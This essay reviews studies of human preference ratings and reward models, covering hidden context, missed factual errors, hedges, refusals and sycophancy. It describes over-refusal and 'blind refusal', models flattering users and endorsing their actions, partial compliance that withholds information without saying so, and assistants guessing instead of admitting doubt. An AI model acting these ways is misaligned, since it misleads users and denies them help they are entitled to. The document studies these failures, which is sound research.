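The 20% detection rate in the worked example could mean that every rater notices one invented fact in five, or that one rater in five notices all of them and the rest notice none. Once the developer pools the choices, both cases give the same 59%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received.

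They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairing and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, this ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Otherwise the two can differ, because Borda count records how many people prefer an answer but not how much more it benefits them.

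Suppose 80% of raters gain 1 point when an assistant leaves out a warning, and 20% lose 10 points because they needed it. The average rater loses 1.2 points, yet the answer without the warning wins 80% of the choices and scores 1.39 higher. Every rater has judged correctly for themselves, so the undervaluing comes entirely from pooling their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns to stop mentioning a grant for poor students because most of its raters are well off. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled choices alone. They also note that giving extreme preferences less weight can be useful, since satisfying a small group with extreme wishes may be dangerous.

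Developers can create hidden context themselves by mixing datasets. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half the pairs of answers on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, and the combined model did so in 25%. The rate for the harmlessness model was only 4%, but that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. When the researchers had a model predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The team tested only reward models and did not train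 an assistant on them.

Even a single rater with consistent tastes can produce a similar distortion if the assistant can't distinguish risky questions from safe ones. Suppose an assistant must answer three questions in the same style. A blunt style is worth 1, 1 and 0 points, a cautious style 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and refusing 0, 0 and 1. The cautious style has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 for the blunt style, but the blunt style beats it on two of the three questions and has the highest Borda count. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use an example like this to introduce a more general result. They treat training as choosing among skills a model already has, and assume the model can't distinguish all prompts. For any such model and any method of learning from preferences, there are tasks on which the trained model falls far short of the best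 possible result, even if raters make unlimited choices without mistakes. The guaranteed shortfall grows with the number of skills.

Zhao and colleagues expect this to harm reasoning habits such as going back to check a step, but think it may not make safety training less effective. They note that developers who know in advance which behaviour they want can tell raters to reward it.

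## Rating experiments on factual errors, confident tone and expressed doubt

The worked example assumed a 20% detection rate, and an early experiment on how people rate AI answers found a similar rate. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which faults lower the overall score people give an answer, and whether a confident tone changes what they notice. Its models are out of date, so the exact rates probably no longer apply, but the design is still a good starting point.

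### What a factual error costs

The researchers collected 900 texts, most of them from four language models and the rest from human writers. The tasks were summarising a news article, writing a product description and answering a how-to question. For each text, one group of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, marked ten kinds of error as present or absent. These included factual errors, harmful content, refusals of reasonable requests and inconsistency, which means misstating something in the prompt, such as a figure in the article. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Both groups saw two texts at a time but judged each one individually instead of choosing the better one.

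Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score, with the others held constant. Six of the ten affected the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. This fits the claim that raters undervalue accuracy, but it rests on few marked errors. The published error rates imply that crowdworkers marked a refusal in only about 17 of the 900 texts and a factual error in about 54. They marked about three texts as harmful, far too few to estimate how much raters care about harm.

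The regression can't separate factual errors that raters missed from those they saw and discounted, so either could explain the low weight for factual errors. The scores and the error labels came from different people, and a scorer who believed a false claim had no reason to lower the score. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement).

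Another result suggests that noticing errors affects overall scores. The people who marked errors also gave overall scores after working through the list, and their scores followed almost every kind of error more closely than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which people who have just looked for errors give them more weight. But part of the difference may arise simply because one person's marks and score usually agree better than those of two different people. General impressions also affected the error marks. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes inserted a text that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored it lower than the text shown with it more than 97% of the time, but they also marked more factual errors in such texts, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

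### How a confident tone hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions about style. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 texts without seeing the instructions, and the researchers checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude texts that crowdworkers marked as refusals.

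| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained the most factual errors and the assertive texts the fewest, but the researchers found the reverse. (The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.) The crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary texts and a tenth of those in assertive ones, even though Hosking and colleagues had asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The people who scored overall quality weren't asked to do this, so they probably noticed even fewer errors.

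These shares are only rough detection rates. The researchers' own figures are based on about 50 to 60 texts for each tone, and the crowdworkers' figures reflect the most common verdict among several people, so a single person may have caught more. But differences of this size would matter in training. In the earlier worked example, if raters who miss an invented fact choose at random, a sound answer would win 76% of comparisons at a detection rate of 57%, 59% at a rate of 21%, and 54% at a rate of 9%, even though raters dislike invented facts equally in all three cases. This is the experiment's best evidence for the first explanation, that raters don't see the property.

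For models like the one tested in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a confident tone is a poor substitute for checking the answer. The study compared how assertive people found the model's explanations with its internal certainty, an estimate of the probability the model assigned to its verdict being right. The explanations concerned political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. The two measures were only weakly related, and the model often wrote assertively when its internal certainty was low.

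How often people notice errors also depends on the task. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) spent almost £800 on crowdworkers, screened them in advance, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% passed, although the check was designed to be simple and visible. The paper concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgements.

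People were better at spotting errors in short pieces of medical advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot exchanges about problems such as heartburn and chest pain. Five of the exchanges contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the exchange, 11% to 36% of participants thought this advice was accurate, and 42% to 77% thought it was inaccurate. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by two points on a seven-point scale, a large drop given how many participants missed the errors. This is evidence that people care about the factual errors they notice, at least when the subject is health and a question draws their attention to accuracy. However, the researchers decided which advice was accurate themselves, without asking a clinician.

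Assertive texts also scored better overall in the work by Hosking and colleagues. A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each text was, and these ratings correlated with overall quality at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is only weak support for the third explanation, that raters dislike doubt, because the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and a persuasive text is likely to be good in other ways. The instruction to be cautious also changed much more than tone, raising the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When the researchers asked one model how to make sloe gin, the cautious version said it didn't know and explained how to make regular gin instead. That answer deserves a low score whatever its tone, because it doesn't answer the question.

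In the same data, Llama 2, which its developer had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, while Command 52B sounded more modest. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence about the effect of training, because the models differed in many other ways, but it does show that an answer can score well without a very confident tone.

### What people do with a hedge

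A cleaner test is to add a hedge to an answer and change nothing else. Most such experiments measure whether people act on the answer (reliance), not how highly they rate it.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They also relied on 84% of those that began "It's most likely", although that phrase expresses some doubt. An experiment that tests only one or two hedges is therefore a poor guide to hedges in general. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on overconfident answers in all five languages it covered, so the problem is not limited to English.

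Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges improve people's decisions. They asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right and four wrong. Everyone could also look things up elsewhere. One group saw answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

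Participants who saw no hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly, while those who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% correctly. The second group also agreed with the search engine less often (74.8% against 80.9%). Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but the differences from the no-hedge group were small enough to be due to chance. People who had no AI got 74.2% right, so the first-person hedges undid most of the harm from a system that was wrong half the time.

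The hedges helped even though Kim and colleagues placed them at random, on right and wrong answers alike. In the first-person group, participants' accuracy on questions the system got wrong was 52.0% with a hedge and 43.6% without one. On questions the system got right, a hedge lowered their accuracy by only three points, from 92.2% to 89.2%. Being more careful helped overall because the system made so many mistakes. With a system that was right 95% of the time, random hedges might well have done more harm than good.

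*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared random-looking hedges with perfectly placed ones. The researchers showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person tells an AI model which puzzle pieces to place but can't see the result. Participants took the instructor's role and decided whether to accept each placement. The model had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time. Participants could not tell right placements from wrong ones by reading the model's original messages, and accepted 79% of the right ones and 78% of the wrong ones.

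The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, which reduced acceptance of wrong placements to 57%. For another group, they also added a hedge to about half of the wrong placements, using their own knowledge of which ones were wrong. Participants in this group understood the hedges and used them well. They accepted 34% of the hedged placements, compared with 59% for the same placements with only the description. They accepted 74% of right placements, none of which had a hedge, compared with 79% with only the description, a difference that could be due to chance.

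A real assistant can't identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so in a further group the hedges followed the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. They fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% were justified, hardly better than the 64% or so expected by chance. Participants accepted 49% of the right placements with these hedges, while those who saw the same placements without a hedge accepted 87%. For wrong placements, the figures were 41% and 57%. The samples were small, and the difference for wrong placements could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people could tell a justified hedge from a mistaken one.

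This is a problem for teaching calibration through ratings. Raters who can't tell whether a hedge is justified can reward doubt or confidence, but not the match between confidence and accuracy. The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues therefore also supports the first explanation, even though raters could see the hedges themselves.

Signs of doubt can also make people more trusting. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants agreed with an AI system more often when it showed its uncertainty word by word, but they got no better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations between parts of an answer led participants to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. By contrast, UC Irvine (2025) reports that adding phrases of uncertainty can help people judge an answer's accuracy.

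### Why a useful hedge can lower the rating

Kim and colleagues also asked participants whether they would want to use the search engine. First-person hedges, which had helped participants most, received the lowest average rating, 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for no hedges and 3.36 for impersonal ones. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". Participants gave these ratings before the debriefing, when the researchers reminded them that some answers might have been wrong, so they had little chance to credit the hedges with saving them from mistakes.

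Of the experiments considered so far, this one gives the clearest sign that people notice expressed doubt and dislike it, but the hedges hardly changed participants' beliefs about the system's ability and honesty, which scored 3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones. Participants' explanations for the hedges may account for the difference between the two wordings. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who were more likely to blame a hard question or conflicting sources. The hedges were placed at random, so disliking them was not unreasonable. The experiment did not test whether people would also dislike a system that hedged only when it should.

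A hedge can also lower a rating when the rater has nothing against doubt. In the earlier bridge example, a rater who trusts confidently stated dates too much values one at 0.2 points. If the assistant admits that it is only 60% sure, the value of the same date falls by 0.8 points to −0.6, because the rater doesn't realise that the confident version is just as doubtful. In the ratings, this mistake would look like a dislike of hedges.

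The puzzle experiment shows the same pattern. Participants who saw only the original messages put the average chance that a placement was right at 78 out of 100. The figure was 67 with precise descriptions, and 56 with descriptions and well-placed hedges. The true figure was 36, so the most accurate group also had the lowest opinion of the model's work. Poelitz and colleagues didn't ask for ratings of quality, but if raters score an answer largely by how likely it seems to be right, the most honest messages would have received the lowest scores.

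Other experiments found no penalty for doubt. Denecke and Gabarron report that a tentative or confident tone made little difference to how people judged medical advice. This is weak evidence, because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way, and because tone did not vary independently of accuracy and disclaimers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger result in its review of earlier work, from an experiment in which Xu and others had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from an AI. People trusted the AI more, were more satisfied and performed better when it expressed medium doubt than when it expressed strong doubt or little or no doubt. This held regardless of how accurate the AI was, so people seem to have liked a moderate tone rather than calibration.

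Wu and colleagues' own experiment, with 304 people, also favoured a moderate tone. Participants gave their view of a factual claim or an opinion before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most. Very confident ones still shifted beliefs but led fewer people to change sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move against its position, often because they had misunderstood it. So some of the penalty for heavy hedging could be for being unclear, which a developer could fix without removing the doubt.

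People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them, even when the styles they choose between differ in more than confidence. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways for an AI to help people evaluate information. The most popular style, which offered an alternative framing, produced no reliable gain in accuracy, while the style that improved accuracy most ranked only in the middle for popularity. A deliberately misleading style was among the least popular, so people did respond to some things that matter. But they can't reward a style for leading them to the right answer if they can't tell which one did.

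This evidence comes from a small number of studies. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers that had varied how confident an AI seemed, with an average of 151 participants. In the experiments on hedges, participants judged one version of an answer at a time, whereas raters in preference training compare answers. None of the participants had to choose between two answers that gave the same date for the bridge, one with a justified hedge and one without. Since the dates would be identical, the hedge could not make one seem less likely to be right than the other. If raters still chose the confident answer, dislike of doubt would be a much more convincing explanation.

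## Rating experiments on refusals

Unlike a hedged answer, a refusal such as "I can't answer that" gives the user nothing to use, even when refusing is sensible. Raters could therefore mark refusals down without objecting to caution or honesty. In the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score more than any other fault, but those were refusals the model should not have made. A fairer test would compare a refusal with the false answer the model would otherwise have given.

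### A false answer or no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came close to this test. They showed 599 people in the US 18 questions, each with a reply from an AI system. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a public test largely about popular misconceptions, and one was whether you should wash chicken before cooking it. For each question, AI models wrote a true answer of two short sentences and a believable false one. The refusal was always "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same words. Each participant saw only one kind of reply to a given question, and the kind varied from person to person.

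One group saw nine true answers, nine false answers and no refusals. Two groups saw eight true answers, eight false answers and two refusals, and another two saw seven true answers, seven false answers and four refusals. In half of the groups with refusals, the system explained that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5 and rated the accuracy of the true and false answers.

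| Group | Satisfaction with true answers | With false answers | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

On average, people were about 1.9 points more satisfied with an answer, true or false, than with a refusal, but only about 0.75 points more satisfied with a true answer than with a false one. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such ratings may learn to guess when it is unsure.

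### Did people know that the answers were false?

Participants rated the false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for the true ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal even when they recognise that the answer is less accurate. This would support the second explanation, that raters see a failure but give it little weight.

But 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, and the average could hide two very different reactions. Take the group that saw two refusals without a reason. Suppose 69% of the ratings for false answers came from people who believed them and were as satisfied as they were with true answers. The other 31% came from people who saw through them and were no more satisfied than with a refusal. Average satisfaction would then be

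0.69 × 3.75 + 0.31 × 1.23 = 2.97

which is almost exactly the observed 2.98. The accuracy ratings would fit as well if the people who saw through the false answers gave them about 1.3, close to "not at all accurate". In that case, nobody would have preferred an answer that they knew to be false, and the result would support the first explanation instead. Real reactions were surely more mixed, but the averages fit both accounts. The researchers have published their data, so others could check whether people who rated a false answer "not at all accurate" still preferred it to a refusal.

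The refusals were also hard to defend, because the questions had known answers and most people would expect an AI system to know whether to wash chicken. Participants probably saw "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" as an over-refusal, and a low rating for it was reasonable. A question the model has no means of answering, like the one about last night's council vote, would better test whether people value an admission of ignorance. The form also asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer", which may have pushed the ratings of refusals towards 1, since a refusal doesn't contain an answer.

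Participants didn't learn that some answers were false until they had finished rating. They hadn't chosen the questions and had no reason to act on the answers, so false answers did them no harm. People might value refusals more if a false answer could harm them, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It found that AI advice made people less willing to decline to answer a question themselves, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. That experiment measured people's own answers, not how they rated an AI's refusals. Nahar and colleagues may also have made participants unusually alert to errors by presenting the study as a test of how well people judge accuracy.

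Finally, nobody chose between a false answer and a refusal to the same question. Direct comparison can reverse people's preferences when an option is hard to judge alone, as with the programmer who had written 70 programs. But it is unlikely to help refusals much, because people can tell that a refusal contains no answer even when they see it alone. People also tend to vote against refusals on public platforms that show two answers together.

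### How often the system refuses

Giving a reason for each refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues infer that explanations cannot make up for frequent refusals. However, people who saw two refusals read each of the two reasons once, while those who saw four read each reason twice. They may have tired of the stock phrases rather than the refusals, since the number of refusals made no difference to ratings when no reason was given.

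Refusals didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate or more confident either. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people don't recognise caution as a sign of good judgement. But refusing was not a sign of better judgement in this experiment. Half of the answers were false in every group (nine out of 18, eight out of 16 or seven out of 14), so participants who gave a refusing system no extra trust were right.

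A well-calibrated assistant would mostly refuse questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose four of the nine false answers in the first group had instead been refusals without a reason, and people had rated each kind of reply as before. The share of answers that were true would have risen from 50% to 64%, but average satisfaction would have fallen from about 3.4 to 3.0. People might eventually have noticed that the remaining answers were more reliable and rated them higher. If they didn't, ratings of single replies would have been lower for the better system.

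People were more lenient about refusals when they judged the system as a whole. After the last question, they rated it on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy and useful and whether they intended to use it again. The system that never refused scored only 0.09 points higher than the others on average, which could be due to chance. Participants were also neutral on average (3.03 out of 5) about whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. However, preference ratings usually concern individual answers, and the same people marked refusals down heavily when they rated those.

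The overall scores also don't show how people differed. Those with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, most favoured the system that never refused. People one standard deviation above average on this measure rated it 0.41 points higher than the refusing systems. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people one standard deviation below average.

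### Refusals of requests that could be harmful

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals made for safety reasons, not because the chatbot lacked the answer. They asked 480 people in the US to role-play eight short exchanges each with chatbots, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings. Each request looked harmless, but participants read a motive for it. For example, they asked how to prevent network intrusions, either as an IT specialist protecting a company or as a hacker hoping to get past its defences.

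The researchers prepared five responses to each request. Full compliance answered it, a direct refusal only declined, an explained refusal added a reason, and a redirection offered related information instead. The fifth, which they call partial compliance, gave general information without specifics and did not indicate that anything had been left out. For half the participants, the chatbot complied fully with innocent requests and used one of the other four responses for harmful ones. For the other half, it did the reverse.

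Participants rated each response on several seven-point scales. The published regression estimates imply the following averages:

| Response | Appropriate, innocent motive | Appropriate, harmful motive | Satisfied, innocent motive | Satisfied, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
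| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the motive accounted for less than 0.1%. The second figure understates the motive's importance because its effects went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. A harmful motive made full compliance seem slightly less appropriate but made a direct refusal seem about one point more appropriate.

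Zheng and colleagues report that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with innocent ones. But people with harmful motives gave open refusals higher average ratings for satisfaction and appropriateness. The researchers based their claim on separate estimates for the motive, the response and whether the two matched. These three effects can't be separated in this experiment, because the motive and the response together determine whether they match. Only the combined effect, which the table gives, can be clearly interpreted.

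Even when the motive was harmful, people rated full compliance as more appropriate than any kind of refusal. One request was "How do vaccines work?", and the harmful motive was to write a speech falsely claiming that vaccines don't work. An accurate answer would hardly help with that, and a chatbot that saw only the question would have no grounds for refusing. The researchers also made sure that none of the responses contained harmful content. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would rate compliance with requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as the one for hidden phone software, and it doesn't show that people want chatbots to help with crimes. The participants were also only acting, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in role.

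The researchers then tested the same kinds of response on five reward models and on GPT-4o as a judge. When they added a harmful motive to an innocent-looking request, most of these models switched from favouring full or partial compliance to favouring direct and explained refusals. Partial compliance, which people disliked least after full compliance, often came last. But when requests looked harmful on the surface, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. Reward models can therefore rate refusals much more favourably than these participants did, so users' dislike of refusals doesn't always carry over into the scores used for training.

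### The refusal or the way it is worded

People care how an assistant refuses. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on requests the model was technically unable to fulfil and one on requests its rules did not allow. Participants found short refusals with no reason the most frustrating, and also less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. These comparisons show that wording matters, but not how much people would still dislike a refusal with the best wording.

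People seem to object mostly to going without an answer and less to being turned away curtly, though the ratings allow only a rough estimate. In the ratings collected by Zheng and colleagues, averaged over both motives, a direct refusal scored 3.45 points lower than full compliance for satisfaction. Adding a reason recovered 0.77 points and redirecting the user recovered 0.71, so either way more than three-quarters of the penalty remained. Reasons helped more with ethical appropriateness, where they recovered 0.91 of the 2.36 points that a direct refusal lost. Partial compliance recovered 2.04 points of satisfaction, but some of that gain came from giving people more information, not just from better wording. In the experiment on false answers, even rare refusals with a reason scored about 1.1 points below false answers.

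A reason given by the system is different from independent evidence that the refusal was right. Researchers do not appear to have tested how raters respond when told that the answer a model withheld would have been false. For harmful requests, the closest equivalent is the assigned motives, because participants given a harmful motive knew something that would justify refusing. Participants rated a direct refusal about one point higher for appropriateness and about 0.7 points higher for satisfaction when their assigned motive was harmful rather than innocent. Knowing why a refusal was justified may therefore improve ratings roughly as much as a polite explanation does. Satisfaction was still low at 2.4, but a participant playing a hacker has good reason to be dissatisfied when a refusal works.

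Some refusals deserve their low ratings. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models decline requests, cites evidence of "blind refusal", where a model won't help someone get around a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd. Ratings of single replies can also miss effects that build up during a conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues this about mental health support, where a refusal can interrupt a longer exchange about a person's problems.

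The popularity of partial compliance is a problem for honesty. Zheng and colleagues designed these responses to look cooperative while being vague. Yet participants rated them about 4.4 out of 7 for transparency, slightly above the 4.3 for refusals that stated a reason. Participants apparently either didn't notice that the chatbot was holding something back or didn't mind. Training on such ratings could teach an assistant to refuse without telling the user.

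## Rating experiments on agreement and flattery

Unlike a refusal, a sycophantic answer gives users something they enjoy, such as hearing that they were right in an argument, so people could reward this failure rather than merely overlook it. The most detailed evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They studied personal advice, where no fact-check can settle who is right, and measured how often AI models take the user's side and what users think of answers that do.

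### How often models take the user's side

The researchers collected 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, mostly in top-voted comments on the discussion site Reddit. They put the same requests to 11 models and had GPT-4o sort all the answers by whether they explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. Their measure was

endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

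The rate was 39% for people and about 87% for the models on average. The lowest model scored 77% and the highest 94%.

Press accounts disagree about the size of this gap because the paper's summary says that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reads this as a relative figure, calling a model "49 percent more likely" than a person to affirm the user's view. Lee (2026) argues in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that it must mean percentage points, and the data support this. A rise from 39% to 87% is 48 percentage points, but more than a doubling in relative terms. The 49 appears to be the average of this gap and the results from two other sets of prompts, 51 and 47.

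The models cleared the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because the models could give only one of two verdicts, and tossing a coin would have cleared the poster half the time. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

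The endorsement rate also leaves out answers that took no clear position, which were the majority. The appendix to an earlier preprint of the paper, under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts needed to include them. As a share of all answers to the advice requests, explicit approval falls to about 25% for the models and 12% for people. The gap is then only 13 points, but the models still approve about twice as often, so "twice as often" is a safer summary than any based on the 49 figure. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and current models may behave differently.

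### What people think of an answer that takes their side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like in tone, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

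The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic answer, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Chat about a real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

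Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. After the chats about real disputes, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot's competence and integrity more, each by a little under half a point.

These ratings don't show that people dislike honesty, because the chatbot that disapproved in the live chats wasn't honest. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, and the researchers had asked for conflicts in which either side might have a point. The published percentages imply that people gave this chatbot about 5 out of 7 for quality. Half a point is a mild penalty for a chatbot that condemns people's behaviour without good grounds. The experiments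 with imagined disputes are the better test, because there the disapproving reply at least matched outside readers' views. But all three lacked a neutral answer. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral answers as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Participants then picked the chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, which is close to a pairwise comparison, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20%. If the Bradley–Terry formula also held for this three-way choice, the sycophantic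 chatbot would score 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than either alternative.

People's stated reasons suggest that they weren't choosing based on the quality of the advice. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

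The appeal did not wear off quickly. In another of their experiments, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three chatbots 12 times over three weeks or were in a control group without a chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful, and they felt more understood as the weeks went on. Afterward, they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). A rating of the chatbot's answers would have captured how helpful people found it, but not their lower satisfaction with other people.

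People may even prefer agreement while recognising what they gain from criticism. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary popular model. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and set out their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart interpret these replies as a sign of greater mental effort, although people may also write more when challenged because they are defending themselves. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

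A developer would therefore get a different ranking by asking these participants which conversation they enjoyed than by asking which taught them more. Neither question measures whether the participants learned anything.

### When flattery costs trust

Other experiments have found that sycophancy lowers trust. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave people questions with known answers. One group used a version of ChatGPT designed to be sycophantic and another used the standard version. After a compulsory period, participants could choose whether to keep using it. Those with the sycophantic version reported less trust in it and were less likely to keep relying on it. Participants could check the answers, so they may have been reacting to errors rather than flattery. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people judge medical advice harshly once they notice that it is wrong.

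*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) is a better test of flattery itself. Its 224 participants talked to chatbots that differed in whether they adapted their opinions to the user's and whether they paid compliments. Agreeing with the user made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made a neutral one seem more authentic and raised trust. Ratings of this kind would therefore discourage gushing praise but encourage chatbots to tell users they are right in a sober tone, which is harder to detect as flattery because it looks like independent judgement.

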